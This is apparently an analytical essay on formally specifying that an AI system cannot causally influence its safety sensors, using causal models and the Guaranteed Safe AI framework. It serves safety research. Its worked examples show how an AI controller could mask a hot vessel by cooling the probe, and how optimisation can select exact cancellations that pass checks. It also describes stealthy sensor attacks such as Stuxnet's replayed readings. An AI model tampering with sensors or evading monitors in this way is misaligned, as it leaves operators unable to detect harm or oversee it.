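# Specifying that an AI system has no causal influence on its safety sensors

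## The AI, its safety sensors and the model a verifier checks

A safety sensor is an instrument that people or automatic systems use to judge whether a machine is running safely. Examples include a temperature probe in a chemical vessel and the radar that measures a car's distance from the vehicle in front. If an AI system controls the machine, its actions may change the sensor's reading without changing the danger, so that an alarm that depends on the reading fails to sound when it should. An obvious remedy is a formal rule that nothing the AI does may affect the sensor. The rule belongs to a branch of AI safety research that seeks mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. Its wording comes from the theory of causal models, which describe what would happen if someone changed one part of a system and left the rest alone.

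### World model, safety specification, verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave a family of such approaches a common name and framework. They argue that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. For stronger assurance, they ask for three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it does not.

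The AI's policy π maps each history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over its next action. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. The safety specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a vessel stays below some temperature. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permitted range. The model returns a set of distributions because some uncertainties have no agreed probability. For example, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a human operator's next action, so the modeller can list the possible behaviours, and the verifier then has to establish the specification for each of them.

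In this definition, observations are an output of the world model. A sensor is therefore part of the model, with only the weaknesses the modeller thought to include, and a proof assumes that the real sensor behaves as modelled. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the specification to contain counterfactual queries about causes, which concern what would have happened under different conditions. Reward functions (the numerical scores that many learning systems maximise) typically cannot express such queries. A rule against causal influence on a sensor is a query of this kind, so the framework allows it.

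Every guarantee in the framework is relative to the world model. If the model leaves out something that matters, a valid proof can still reach a false conclusion about the real system. The paper quantifies this for a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A policy that provably meets its specification in the model then meets it in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90 per cent over 100 steps and 37 per cent over 1,000. The value of ε must also hold for the policy that is actually running. If engineers measured the model's errors only while nothing interfered with the sensors, their measurements don't cover a policy that does interfere.

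The paper anticipates the objection that the world may be too complex to model well enough. It replies that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. This reply is fair but incomplete, because an explicit assumption doesn't protect anyone until it is checked, and once the system is running, the check depends on sensors.

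### What the guarantee needs from its sensors

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the AI system at run time for signs that the world model is inaccurate. The monitor compares incoming observations with what the model allows and switches control to a backup system if they don't match. Switching the AI off is not always an option, because a moving car, for example, still needs a controller. In their driving example, the monitor checks whether the assumptions about the car's operating conditions still hold. The backup has its own, more restricted specification and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings.

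Driving also shows how a safety proof depends on sensors. Suppose a verifier proves that a car always keeps enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead. The controller acts on a measured gap, so the proof must assume that the measurement is within, say, half a metre of the true gap. If the radar reads 40 metres when the true gap is 15, that assumption is false, and the car may crash even though the proof is valid.

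Tampering here means any action by the AI that makes a sensor's reading differ from what the sensor should report. It makes a premise of the guarantee's proof false, and it also corrupts the observations that the run-time monitor would have used to detect this. Redundant sensors help less than one might expect. If two sensors each fail at most once in a thousand uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in a million uses. That bound no longer holds if one action by the AI can disturb both sensors, because their failures are then not independent.

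Hardware offers some protection. Dalrymple and colleagues take up a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to build systems from simple, provably compliant parts, including sensors, with a protocol that reveals failure or tampering. In one version, interfering with a device erases its private keys, so it can no longer pass for an intact one. This addresses attacks on the device, but an AI may also be able to change the reading by acting on the air around it.

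### The research programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on the framework through a programme that Dalrymple directed until recently. The programme's budget is £59m, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show AI systems doing valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

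ARIA announced a change of direction from that plan in November 2025, citing the speed of frontier AI progress (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). Nora Ammann, the new programme director, published the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It moves £18m set aside for machine-learning work into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. Applications now begin with cybersecurity. ARIA dropped a planned second call for projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, but existing projects will run to their scheduled end.

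The current funding call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs under stated threat models, and ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* gives the amount as £20m. Dalrymple remains a technical adviser, but *Alignment with Awakening*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with him, describes his turn towards an approach based on moral realism.

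Ammann still plans to use run-time monitoring to check whether incoming observations are consistent with the mathematical model, and still expects the programme to reach physical systems as the tools mature. But the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and its first large demonstrations will concern software. It will therefore do less direct testing of guarantees about plants and vehicles than the 2024 plan set out.

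In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) of the University of York propose machine-verifiable world models that use causal equations to describe the conditions under which a system can operate safely. They illustrate the method with hazard analysis for autonomous driving and name run-time monitoring among its uses.

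*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026), a companion piece by the lead author, makes the case for causal equations most clearly. It points out that a predictive model may learn that poor visibility goes together with collisions. Safety engineers need to know how the risk changes when visibility itself deteriorates or sensor readings become less certain, which they cannot determine from a correlation alone.

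### A heater, a fan and a temperature probe

A small example is enough to introduce the causal vocabulary. An AI controls a heater H and a fan F, each of which is either off (0) or on (1). The heater warms a vessel, and a probe reports the vessel's temperature to an alarm. The fan blows on the probe only. Write T for the measured quantity, the true temperature of the vessel in degrees Celsius, and M for the sensor reading. Then

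T = 20 + 5H

M = T − 5F

and the alarm sounds when M is 24 or more. The AI has four possible actions.

| Heater H | Fan F | Vessel temperature T | Sensor reading M | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | silent |
| 1 | 0 | 25 | 25 | sounds |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 15 | silent |
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 20 | silent |

With the heater and fan both on, the vessel is as hot as it is with the heater alone, but the reading is the same as when both are off. An operator who sees only M = 20 cannot tell whether the vessel is hot or cold. The probe still correctly reports the temperature of its own tip, so a tamper-revealing casing would show no sign of tampering.

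The two equations form a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a random term. The random terms here are zero to keep the arithmetic exact, but a more realistic model would add measurement noise to M and variation in room temperature to T. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, so its arrows run from H to T, from T to M and from F to M. A directed path is a chain of arrows in which each arrow starts where the previous one ends. The heater's directed path to the reading, H → T → M, goes through the vessel, but the fan's path, F → M, does not.

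An intervention forces a variable to take a chosen value. The intervention do(F = 1), for example, replaces the equation that normally sets the fan's position with F = 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. An intervention can affect only variables downstream of the one it sets. For example, do(M = 20) amounts to rewiring the display so that it always shows 20, which doesn't change the vessel's temperature.

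Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Suppose the AI runs the heater half the time and always switches the fan on and off with it. In the records, the vessel is at 25 degrees whenever the fan is on, so the probability of T = 25 given F = 1 is 1. But the fan does not heat the vessel. If an engineer forces the fan on and leaves the heater on its usual schedule, the probability of T = 25 given do(F = 1) is one half. A model fitted to the records alone could predict the vessel's temperature well from the fan and still be wrong about the fan's effect.

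Causal equations can also be used to say whether one particular event caused another. In the simplified definition that Dalrymple and colleagues use, one event rather than another causes an outcome if the outcome would have been different had the other event happened. So when the heater is on, F = 1 rather than F = 0 causes the alarm to be silent rather than to sound.

A causal influence diagram adds an agent to the graph. Chance nodes stand for ordinary variables, such as T and M, whose values depend on their causes. In this example, the causes fully determine those values. Decision nodes, here H and F, stand for the agent's choices. Utility nodes stand for what the designers optimise the agent to achieve. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent knows the variable's value when it chooses.

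Suppose that training gives the AI one point for running the heater and subtracts two when the alarm sounds. The diagram now has a utility node with arrows from H and M. Leaving both devices off scores 0, the heater alone scores −1, the fan alone scores 0, and heater and fan together score 1. The best policy is therefore to heat the vessel and cool the probe, and the AI needs no notion of deceiving anyone to arrive at it.

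With the same numbers, a correct proof can fail to protect the vessel. If the modeller overlooks the draught from the fan and writes M = T, a verifier that checks all four actions will correctly find that, in this world model, the alarm sounds whenever the vessel reaches 24 degrees. In the real plant, that claim is false for one of the four actions, the one with the highest score.

### The proposed ban

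A modeller who knows about the fan can put it in the equations and forbid its use. The harder cases are the routes to the probe that nobody has listed, and it is tempting to cover them all at once with a general requirement on the reading:

*The AI's actions must have zero causal influence, by any route, on the sensor reading.*

This requirement, the exact ban, resembles a type of specification that Dalrymple and colleagues call conservative, which demands more than safety strictly needs so that it is easier to state. Their examples include the requirement that an AI have no incentive to influence any part of the external world. The exact ban covers only one variable, but it rules out influence as well as incentive. "Zero causal influence" has several possible formal definitions, which do not agree in every case. On a plain reading, the phrase covers the heater as well as the fan, since both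 change M.

The question is whether anyone can write such a ban so that it is both true and useful. It is true if an AI system can satisfy it while doing its job, in the physical plant as well as in the equations. It is useful if satisfying it keeps the sensor reading informative about the vessel.

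## Four definitions of "no causal influence" and what each one misses

An engineer can check whether an AI's actions influence a sensor in a world model by inspecting the model's graph, solving its equations, computing the probability of each reading, or comparing the readings under two policies. Each method yields a formal version of the exact ban. The four versions often agree, but they disagree when influences cancel or when chance hides them, and an AI system may be able to bring about either situation.

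Let d be a complete action, which in the heater example is a setting of both devices, and let s be a state of the world, which is one value for every random term in the model. Together they determine the reading, written M[s, d]. The notation comes from *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1995), which defines causation in terms of choices and their outcomes. The paper uses an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth still in its shell. Breaking the sixth into the bowl gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and spoils the other five if it is bad. The act and the state of the egg together determine the outcome, so the cook is uncertain only about the egg.

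| Version | Condition for zero influence | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical | No directed path leads from the AI's decision to M | Every arrow in the causal graph |
| Unit-level | M[s, d₁] = M[s, d₂] for every possible s and all actions d₁ and d₂ | The equations, including how the random terms enter them |
| Distributional | P(M = m ∣ do(d₁)) = P(M = m ∣ do(d₂)) for every m and all actions d₁ and d₂ | The probability of each reading under each action |
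| Policy-relative | P(M = m ∣ π) = P(M = m ∣ π₀) for every m | The probability of each reading under the AI's policy π and under a baseline policy π₀ |

Heckerman and Shachter call a variable "unresponsive to the decision" if it meets the unit-level condition. The baseline π₀ is the policy the modeller chooses to compare against, such as leaving both devices off or running the plant's previous controller.

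### From no path to no difference

The graphical version implies the unit-level version, which implies the distributional version. Galles and Pearl (1997), in *Axioms of causal relevance*, prove the first implication by substitution. They start with the equation for M and replace each variable on its right-hand side, apart from the decision, with that variable's own equation. They repeat this until only random terms and possibly the decision remain, which always happens eventually in a graph without loops. Each replacement brings in only direct causes of the variable it removes, so everything that appears has a directed path to M. If the decision has no such path, it never appears. M is then a function of s alone, and M[s, d₁] = M[s, d₂] for every pair of actions.

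The second step is a sum. The probability of a reading m under do(d) is the total probability of the states in which that action produces m:

P(M = m | do(d)) = Σ P(s), summed over all s with M[s, d] = m.

If M is unresponsive, the same states produce m whichever action the AI takes. Their total probability is therefore the same for every d, which is the distributional condition.

Unresponsiveness also implies the policy-relative version for any baseline. A reading that depends on s alone has the same distribution under every policy, including policies that react to what the AI observes. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the graphical form of this fact, which is that the distribution of any variable not downstream of the decision is independent of the policy.

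The graphical version appeals to a verifier because drawing an arrow for an effect that does not exist in the real plant cannot cause a false pass; it can only make the condition harder to meet. A missing arrow can cause one, as happened when the modeller overlooked the fan's draught. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that a world model include all potential effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate them. For a graph, that means drawing an arrow wherever the modeller cannot rule one out. In a plant of any size, this quickly connects the AI's decisions to nearly everything, which makes the condition hard to satisfy.

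### Two paths that cancel

The implications do not run backwards. To see why the unit-level version does not imply the graphical one, wire the fan to the heater so that F = H and the AI chooses only H. Then

M = T − 5F = (20 + 5H) − 5H = 20.

The reading M is 20 degrees whether the heater is on or off, so M is unresponsive. Yet the graph has two directed paths from the decision to the reading, H → T → M through the vessel and H → F → M through the draught. Each path would change the reading by 5 degrees if the other were cut, but together they cancel. The heater still warms the vessel from 20 to 25 degrees, and a unit-level check passes this arrangement even though it keeps the probe from registering the warming.

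Galles and Pearl discuss a model of the same form and decline to call the first variable irrelevant to the last. Their unit-level definition of causal irrelevance is stricter than plain unresponsiveness, since it requires the outcome to stay the same in every state even when an experimenter holds any other variables fixed. In the wired plant, holding the fan off with do(F = 0) reveals the heater's influence, because the reading then rises from 20 to 25 when the heater comes on.

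Even this stricter definition is weaker than the graphical version. In another of their models, X and U are each 0 or 1, W = X + 2U, and Y is 1 exactly when W is greater than 1. Changing X always changes W, and a large enough change in W changes Y, so the graph contains the path X → W → Y. But W exceeds 1 only when U = 1, whatever X is, so changing X never changes Y, whether or not other variables are held fixed. A sensor that reports in coarse steps can hide a small influence in this way, as long as the influence never moves the underlying value across a step. The graphical version is too strict here, because it forbids an action that makes no difference to the reading in any state.

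### A coin that hides the action

The distributional version can hold even when the AI's action changes every individual reading. Suppose the AI's action A and a fair coin toss C each take the value 0 or 1. The sensor reports a single bit M, the exclusive-or of A and C, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

| Coin C | Reading M if A = 0 | Reading M if A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

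In each row, changing the action flips the reading M, which is the largest effect it can have on a one-bit variable. In each column, the two readings are equally likely, so P(M = 1 | do(A = 0)) and P(M = 1 | do(A = 1)) are both one half, and the distributional condition holds exactly.

Heckerman and Shachter make the point with a bet on a fair coin. Someone bets on heads or tails, and the person tossing the coin doesn't know which. However the coin lands, one bet wins and the other loses, so the choice of bet decides whether the bettor wins. But the chance of winning is one half for either bet.

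Their example also shows how the graphical definition can fail. In the influence diagrams that decision analysts ordinarily use, an arrow into a chance variable represents probabilistic dependence. If the modeller leaves out the coin, winning does not depend probabilistically on the bet, so the diagram needs no arrow between them. An engineer who then looks for a directed path will find none, even though the bet is a cause of the result. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the arrows in their diagrams reflect the causal structure of the environment. Whoever draws the graph has to justify that assumption with more than data on dependence.

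Experiments have a similar limit. Heckerman and Shachter list four possible states of the world for a smoker deciding whether to quit: cancer only if he continues, cancer only if he quits, cancer either way, and cancer neither way. In one hypothetical population, half the people get cancer either way and half never do. In another, half get it only if they continue and half only if they quit. In both populations, a perfect randomised trial would find cancer in half of those who continue and half of those who quit, even though smoking affects nobody's outcome in the first population and everyone's in the second. The trial cannot distinguish the two populations because nobody can both continue and quit.

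Engineers who repeatedly set A and count readings likewise cannot distinguish a sensor that reports only the coin (M = C) from one that reports the exclusive-or. The unit-level version holds for the first sensor but not the second. Engineers can therefore test the distributional version by running the plant, but to establish the unit-level version they need the equations and a reason to believe them.

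### When the AI can see the coin

A change that nobody can detect in the statistics can still be harmful if the AI sees the coin before acting. The AI can then choose A = C, which makes the reading 0 every time, or A = 1 − C, which makes it 1 every time. This gives it complete control of the sensor, although the distributional condition still holds for both of its actions.

This happens because the do-operator, as in do(A = 1), cuts the link from the AI's observations to its action. A policy that reacts to the coin uses that link. Galles and Pearl give an example in which Y is 1 whenever X matches a hidden fair coin. Without intervention, X copies the coin, so Y is always 1. If an experimenter sets X to either value, Y is 1 only half the time, so tests with fixed actions would suggest that X has no effect on Y.

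The distributional version implies the policy-relative version for policies whose actions are statistically independent of the random terms in M. The distribution of M under such a policy is a weighted average of its distributions under the separate actions, which are all the same. The implication no longer holds once the AI can measure something about the sensor's noise. For example, engineers may model the effect of a draught on a probe as random error, while the AI can detect the draught with its own instrument.

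At the other extreme, suppose that a policy can observe the entire state, and that the model has finitely many states, each with positive probability. Requiring M to have the same distribution under every such policy is then equivalent to the unit-level version. Suppose that M[s*, d₁] differs from M[s*, d₂] for some state s*, and compare the policy that always takes d₁ with one that takes d₂ in s* and d₁ everywhere else. The probability of the reading M[s*, d₁] is lower by P(s*) under the second policy, so the two distributions differ. The protection that the distributional version gives therefore depends on how little the AI can find out about s.

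### Choosing a baseline

Only the policy-relative definition tests the AI's actual behaviour. The other three test what its available actions could do, so either every policy passes or every policy fails. This makes the policy-relative definition more flexible, but its result depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

Suppose the baseline in the original plant, where the heater and fan have separate controls, is to leave both off. A policy that runs them together gives the same reading as the baseline, so it passes even though it hides a hot vessel. Running the heater alone fails because it changes the reading to 25, even though that reading is true.

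A more active baseline is of limited help. Suppose the baseline policy runs the heater at random half the time and never uses the fan. The probe then reads 20 half the time and 25 half the time, and the alarm sounds whenever the vessel is hot. Another policy keeps the heater on permanently and runs the fan at random half the time. Its readings are also split equally between 20 and 25, and the alarm sounds just as often, but the vessel is always at 25 degrees and the alarm is silent half the time. The comparison misses this because it covers only the distribution of readings, which is the same for both policies, and not how the readings relate to the temperature.

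Any baseline also meets the condition when compared with itself, so if the previous controller already interfered with the probe, a new policy that interferes in the same proportions passes.

### Faithfulness and the chosen cancellation

People who infer causes from data usually rule out cancelling paths by assuming faithfulness. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) defines faithfulness as the requirement that no correlation or conditional correlation among the variables is zero unless the causal graph implies that it is. He summarizes this as "no causation without correlation".

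Galles and Pearl use a related condition, stability, for the effects of interventions. A causal irrelevance is stable if it holds under every change to the equations that leaves each variable with the same direct causes. The wired fan fails this test, since a fan that cooled the probe by 4 degrees instead of 5 would let the reading rise by 1. The coin example also fails, because if an ordinary "or" replaces the exclusive-or, setting A = 1 makes the reading 1 every time. Galles and Pearl prove that in a stable model, the distributional condition holds if and only if there is no directed path. The graphical, unit-level and distributional versions are then equivalent, and a set of experiments that found no effect would establish all three.

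The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. If the fan cools the probe by k degrees, the wired plant gives M = 20 + (5 − k)H. If k is drawn from a continuous distribution, the chance that it is exactly 5 is zero. The coin also hides the influence only if its probabilities are exactly one half each, as *Quantum Causal Models* (2019) points out for a similar example. With a coin that lands on 1 with probability p, the chance of a reading of 1 is p under one action and 1 − p under the other. At p = 0.51 the gap is two percentage points. This is detectable, though by a standard calculation an experimenter would need roughly 10,000 readings for each action to have a good chance of detecting it.

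This defence assumes that the parameters are set without regard to whether the paths cancel. Kennaway studies a large class of systems for which that is false. A control system, such as a thermostat or a car's cruise control, acts to keep some quantity constant by cancelling outside influences on it. In his simplest simulation, a controller adjusts its output at a rate proportional to its error while a slowly varying disturbance pushes on the controlled quantity. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the disturbance had a correlation of only 0.043 with the quantity it directly affected, too small to distinguish from zero in a run of that kind. Its correlation with the controller's output, which it affected only through that quantity, was −0.999. The controller neither measured nor modelled the disturbance. The pattern persists when the controller's parameters change, so it does not depend on delicate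 tuning.

Kennaway's systems are simple feedback loops, not learning agents, and their cancellation is very good but not perfect. In that simulation, the controlled quantity still varied by about one twenty-third as much as the disturbance. A verifier with the exact equations would find this remaining variation and reject the system under the distributional version, but an engineer with a finite record of readings might not. So the evidence is strongest against using tests on a running system to show that an influence is absent.

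Exact cancellation can also be deliberate. *A general framework for cyclic and fine-tuned causal models* (2021) gives the example of the one-time pad, which encrypts a message by taking the exclusive-or of each bit with a bit of a secret random key. The message is a cause of the encrypted text, but the text carries no information about the message as long as the key is uniformly random and stays private. The cancellation works as it does in the coin example, and the cipher's security depends on it.

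An optimiser can produce the same exact cancellation without anyone intending it. Suppose that the AI's training rewards a hot vessel and penalises any change in the reading, and that the fan has a variable speed. The highest-scoring policy heats the vessel and runs the fan at exactly the speed that keeps the reading constant. Training therefore selects a value of k that had probability zero under a random draw. Faithfulness is thus least safe to assume when the specification is used as a training target and rewards violations of faithfulness.

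Some checks for cancellation exist. Kennaway describes the Test for the Controlled Variable, in which an experimenter pushes on a quantity that ought to move and, if it doesn't, suspects that a controller is compensating. For the probe, this would mean warming the tip by a known amount and seeing whether the reading rises. The test can reveal a fan that responds to the reading, but not the wired fan, which follows the heater regardless of the probe. An engineer would find that fan by holding it still while switching the heater. No general procedure covers every case. When cancellation is possible, *Characterizing Signalling* (2024) describes inferring causes from the observable effects of interventions as little explored, even outside quantum physics.

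### Influence relative to a list of actions

Unlike most writers on causation, Heckerman and Shachter make every causal claim relative to a set of available decisions. Their example is whether a person's sex causes breast cancer. Someone may consistently believe that changing an embryo's chromosomes at conception would alter the risk but that a surgical sex change at birth would not. On their definition, sex is then a cause of breast cancer with respect to the first decision but not the second. In such a case, they consider it meaningless to say that sex causes breast cancer without specifying the decision.

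In the wired fan example, if the AI can only switch both devices on or off together, the sensor reading is unresponsive to its decision. If the AI also gets a separate switch for the fan, the reading becomes responsive, even though the probe, the vessel and the air between them are unchanged. A certificate that a sensor is unresponsive therefore has to list the actions it covers. It stops being valid when an upgrade adds an actuator or a software permission, or when someone discovers that an existing output has an effect nobody had counted as an action.

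Galles and Pearl instead treat causal relevance as a property of the mechanisms in the model, regardless of which actions are available. By their definition, the heater influences the reading even in the wired plant, because an intervention on the fan would reveal the influence. This definition is safer where the list of actions may be incomplete, but it also counts influences that only an intervention beyond the AI's reach could expose, so it can reject a harmless design. The exact ban is worded in terms of "the AI's actions", which fits Heckerman and Shachter's approach, provided that the list of actions is complete. Heckerman and Shachter also define a limited form of unresponsiveness, which allows a variable to change only when some other named variable does, and which is useful for weaker bans.

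### Specifications that compare several runs

A single run of the plant can violate an ordinary safety requirement, such as "the alarm sounds whenever the vessel reaches 24 degrees", and a complete log of that run is enough to show the violation. The unit-level version instead concerns pairs of runs that share a state and differ in the action. A log with the heater on, the fan on and a reading of 20 does not show whether the reading would have been different under another action. Computer scientists call a requirement on sets of runs a hyperproperty. The distributional and policy-relative versions are also hyperproperties, because they compare probabilities taken over many runs. The graphical version concerns the structure of the model and involves no runs.

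Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow hyperproperties in safety specifications. Their specification ψ(π, m) takes the whole world model as an input, so a verifier can evaluate the model under one action, then under another from the same starting point. Computer security has established methods for proving hyperproperties.

A specification may be permitted even if the world model cannot support it. A model that gives only the probabilities of readings, as the framework's basic definition allows, cannot distinguish the sensor M = C from M = A ⊕ C (where ⊕ is exclusive-or), because their readings have the same distribution under each action. Such a model can support the distributional version and, for policies that cannot see the coin, the policy-relative version. To state the unit-level version, the modeller has to include the coin explicitly, either as part of the state or as a random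 term in a structural causal model.

Because the framework allows uncertainty without agreed probabilities, the specification must also say which runs to compare. Suppose the model lists two things a human operator might do, open a door beside the vessel or leave it shut, and an open door cools the probe. If a verifier compared a run with the door open to a run with it shut, it would find a difference in the reading that the AI did not cause. The specification must therefore require the operator to behave the same way in both runs. That is reasonable if the operator cannot see what the AI is doing. But if the operator opens the door because the AI has made the room hot, the AI has influenced the reading through the operator, and holding the door fixed would hide that influence.

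## Why an exact ban makes the sensor useless

Even if the world model is correct in every detail, including the fan's draught, and the verifier can compute whatever the specification requires, an exact ban does not protect the vessel. Under three of the four definitions of influence, every policy gets the same verdict. Under the fourth, policies that hide the heat pass and policies that show it fail. If a sensor satisfies the ban, nobody can use it to find out what the AI has done.

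### Every policy or none

Everitt and colleagues define a structural causal influence model as a causal influence diagram with a function for every variable except the decision. The policy supplies the decision's function. The graphical, unit-level and distributional versions of the ban use only the rest of the model. They compare the readings that the available actions would produce, so replacing one policy with another cannot change whether the ban is satisfied. In the notation of the guaranteed-safety framework, ψ(π, m) has the same value for every π.

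In the original plant, switching on only the heater raises the reading from 20 to 25, which is enough to fail the check. A policy that leaves both devices off permanently also fails, because the AI could have switched the heater on. The ban is therefore unsatisfiable, meaning no policy meets it. In a model where no action changes the reading, the ban is vacuous because every policy meets it, including one that overheats the vessel. In both cases the result depends only on the plant, so it gives the verifier no information about the policy.

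The verdict changes only if engineers change the equipment or the actions available to the AI. Here is the unit-level check for six versions of the plant.

| What the AI controls | Possible readings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Heater and fan on separate switches | 15, 20, 25 | fails |
| Heater only, fan removed | 20, 25 | fails |
| Fan only, heater removed | 15, 20 | fails |
| Heater and fan on one switch | 20 | passes |
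| Neither device | 20 | passes |
| Both devices, with the display rewired to show 20 | 20 | passes |

Removing the fan from the original plant is an improvement because the AI can no longer mask the heat, but the plant fails the exact ban both before and after the change. If the heater and fan share a switch, the plant passes because the fan always masks the heater, and removing the fan makes it fail. The other plants that pass are one where the AI cannot heat anything and one with a dead display. The graphical version of the ban would reject the plant with the shared switch but still pass the one with the dead display.

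Heckerman and Shachter make causal claims relative to a list of decisions, which suggests that the verifier could avoid the problem by comparing only the actions that a given policy might take. The result would then depend on the policy. But a policy that always takes the same action passes automatically, since there is no second action to compare. A policy that alternates between leaving both devices off and running both also passes, because the reading stays at 20. A policy that alternates between leaving both off and heating with the fan off fails.

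### Honest heating fails, masked heating passes

The policy-relative version distinguishes between policies, but it errs in the same direction. With the idle plant as the baseline, heating the vessel passes if the fan is on but fails if it is off, as in the earlier example. A policy that chooses among the four actions at random passes only if it never runs the heater or the fan alone. So every passing policy that heats the vessel also runs the fan while doing so.

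This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Suppose the sensor is accurate under the baseline, so that M = T, and a new policy changes the distribution of T. If the sensor were still accurate, the distribution of M would change in the same way and the policy would violate the ban. A policy that changes the distribution of T can therefore satisfy the ban only if the sensor is sometimes wrong under that policy.

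Training an AI under the ban can even give it a reason to tamper. Suppose the AI earns one point for running the heater and loses nothing when the alarm sounds. It then gains nothing by using the fan. If the engineers add the ban, with the idle plant as the baseline, the only permitted way to earn the point is to run the heater with the fan on.

If honest heating is the baseline, the verdicts reverse. The reading must then be 25, which only the heater alone produces. But this specification prescribes a single action, so the AI is never allowed to switch the heater off. It also works only because the heater has one setting. If a higher setting brought the vessel to 30 degrees, running the fan as well would bring the reading back to 25, and that policy would pass.

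The well-known Stuxnet attack, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment facility in 2010, worked by matching a baseline. According to *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), the malware recorded sensor values for 21 seconds before each attack, then replayed them in a loop while the centrifuges ran fast enough to tear themselves apart. Each replayed value came from normal operation, so comparing single readings with the baseline would have found little wrong, though comparing long sequences could have found the repetition. A policy-relative ban therefore has to specify whether M is one reading or the whole record, although a long enough recording would also defeat a comparison of sequences.

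### An alarm no better than chance

The next problem arises even if no policy ever misuses the sensor. Let a(m) be the probability that the alarm sounds when the reading is m. For the probe, a(m) is 1 if m is at least 24 and 0 otherwise. For any action d,

P(alarm | do(d)) = Σ a(m) P(M = m | do(d)), summed over all m.

The distributional version requires P(M = m | do(d)) to be the same for every d. The alarm responds only to the reading, so a(m) does not depend on d either, and the sum is a constant, α. Let d₀ be an action that never causes harm and d₁ one that always does. The alarm's false-alarm rate, P(alarm | do(d₀)), and its detection rate, P(alarm | do(d₁)), then both equal α.

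Under an exact ban, an alarm that sounds in 1 per cent of safe runs also sounds in 1 per cent of harmful ones. If engineers lower the threshold until it catches 99 per cent of harmful runs, it also sounds in 99 per cent of safe runs. Better processing of the reading cannot help, because this result holds for any alarm rule a(m). The graphical and unit-level versions of the ban imply the distributional one, so they have the same consequence.

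The derivation applies to everything the alarm reads, taken together. Two sensors can each meet the distributional version and together still reveal the AI's action. In the earlier exclusive-or example, if a second sensor reports the coin, the two readings differ exactly when the action is 1. This can't happen under the unit-level version, because if each reading depends only on the state of the world, so does the pair.

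Harm often depends on the state as well as the action, so the result has to be stated for the states in which d₁ causes harm and d₀ does not. If M is unresponsive, then in each of these states the alarm sounds under both actions or under neither. Its detection rate for harm that the AI causes is therefore the rate at which it would have sounded in those states if the AI had chosen d₀.

That rate can be high. Suppose that running a pump causes a leak only during an earthquake, and that a seismometer triggers the alarm. The alarm then sounds at every leak, even if the pump has no effect on the seismometer. But it would have sounded in the same earthquakes with the pump off, so people can learn from it that running the pump has become dangerous, but not whether the AI ran it.

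Heckerman and Shachter point out that a decision maker cannot observe a responsive variable before choosing, because its value depends on the choice. An unresponsive reading does not depend on the choice, so someone who knew the state of the world could write it down before the AI acted. The AI also cannot use such a reading for control. For example, a thermostat that heats until the probe reads 22 degrees will never stop if heating cannot change the reading.

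*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) defines an attack as strictly stealthy if no detector is more likely to raise an alarm during the attack than without it. The distributional ban makes everything the AI can do strictly stealthy with respect to the sensor.

Relaxing the ban to allow a little influence makes the sensor only slightly more useful. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) defines an attack as ε-stealthy if no detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than ε. A ban that lets any two actions differ by at most ε in the probability they give to any set of readings imposes the same limit. If ε is 0.05, an alarm that sounds in 1 per cent of safe runs catches at most 6 per cent of harmful ones.

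### Output decoupling and undetectable attacks

Control theory has an exact test for whether inputs can reach a sensor. In the standard linear model, a vector x holds the plant's state, u its inputs and y its sensor readings:

x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

A, B and C are matrices, and an input u contributes CBu to the reading after one step, CABu after two, CA²Bu after three, and so on. With n state variables, inputs never affect the reading if and only if CAᵏB = 0 for k = 0, 1, …, n − 1. Higher powers need no check because Aⁿ is a weighted sum of the lower ones (the Cayley–Hamilton theorem). This condition, called output decoupling, is the unit-level ban for a linear plant.

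*Actuator Security Indices Based on Perfect Undetectability* (Milošević, Teixeira and colleagues, 2018) measures how exposed actuators are to attack. Actuators are devices, such as heaters or valves, that act on the plant. An attack is perfectly undetectable if it leaves no trace in the sensor readings. An actuator's security index is the smallest number of components, including that actuator, that an attacker must control to use it in such an attack, so a low index means high exposure.

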